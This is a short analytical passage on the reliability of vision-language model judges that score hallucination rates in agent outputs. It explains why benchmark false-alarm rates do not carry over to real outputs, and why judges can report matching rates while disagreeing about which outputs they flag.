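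The benchmark results do not transfer well enough to other outputs to correct the hallucination rate each judge reports for that judge's known mistakes. Qwen3-VL wrongly flagged about 35% of the benchmark's clean items (calculated for this reference from the benchmark results). Yet it flagged only 23% to 26% of all outputs from the trained agents, including the real hallucinations, so its false-alarm rate on those outputs must have been much lower. The benchmark deliberately includes valid actions that differ from the reference answer, and these are probably harder to recognize as clean than most ordinary outputs.

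Judges can report similar hallucination rates while disagreeing about which outputs contain hallucinations. All three judges put Qwen2.5-VL's rate at about 57%, but two judges that each flag 57 of 100 outputs could have as few as 14 in common. To show how far the judges agree, researchers would need to publish how often each pair gave the same answer on the same output, along with the types each judge chose.
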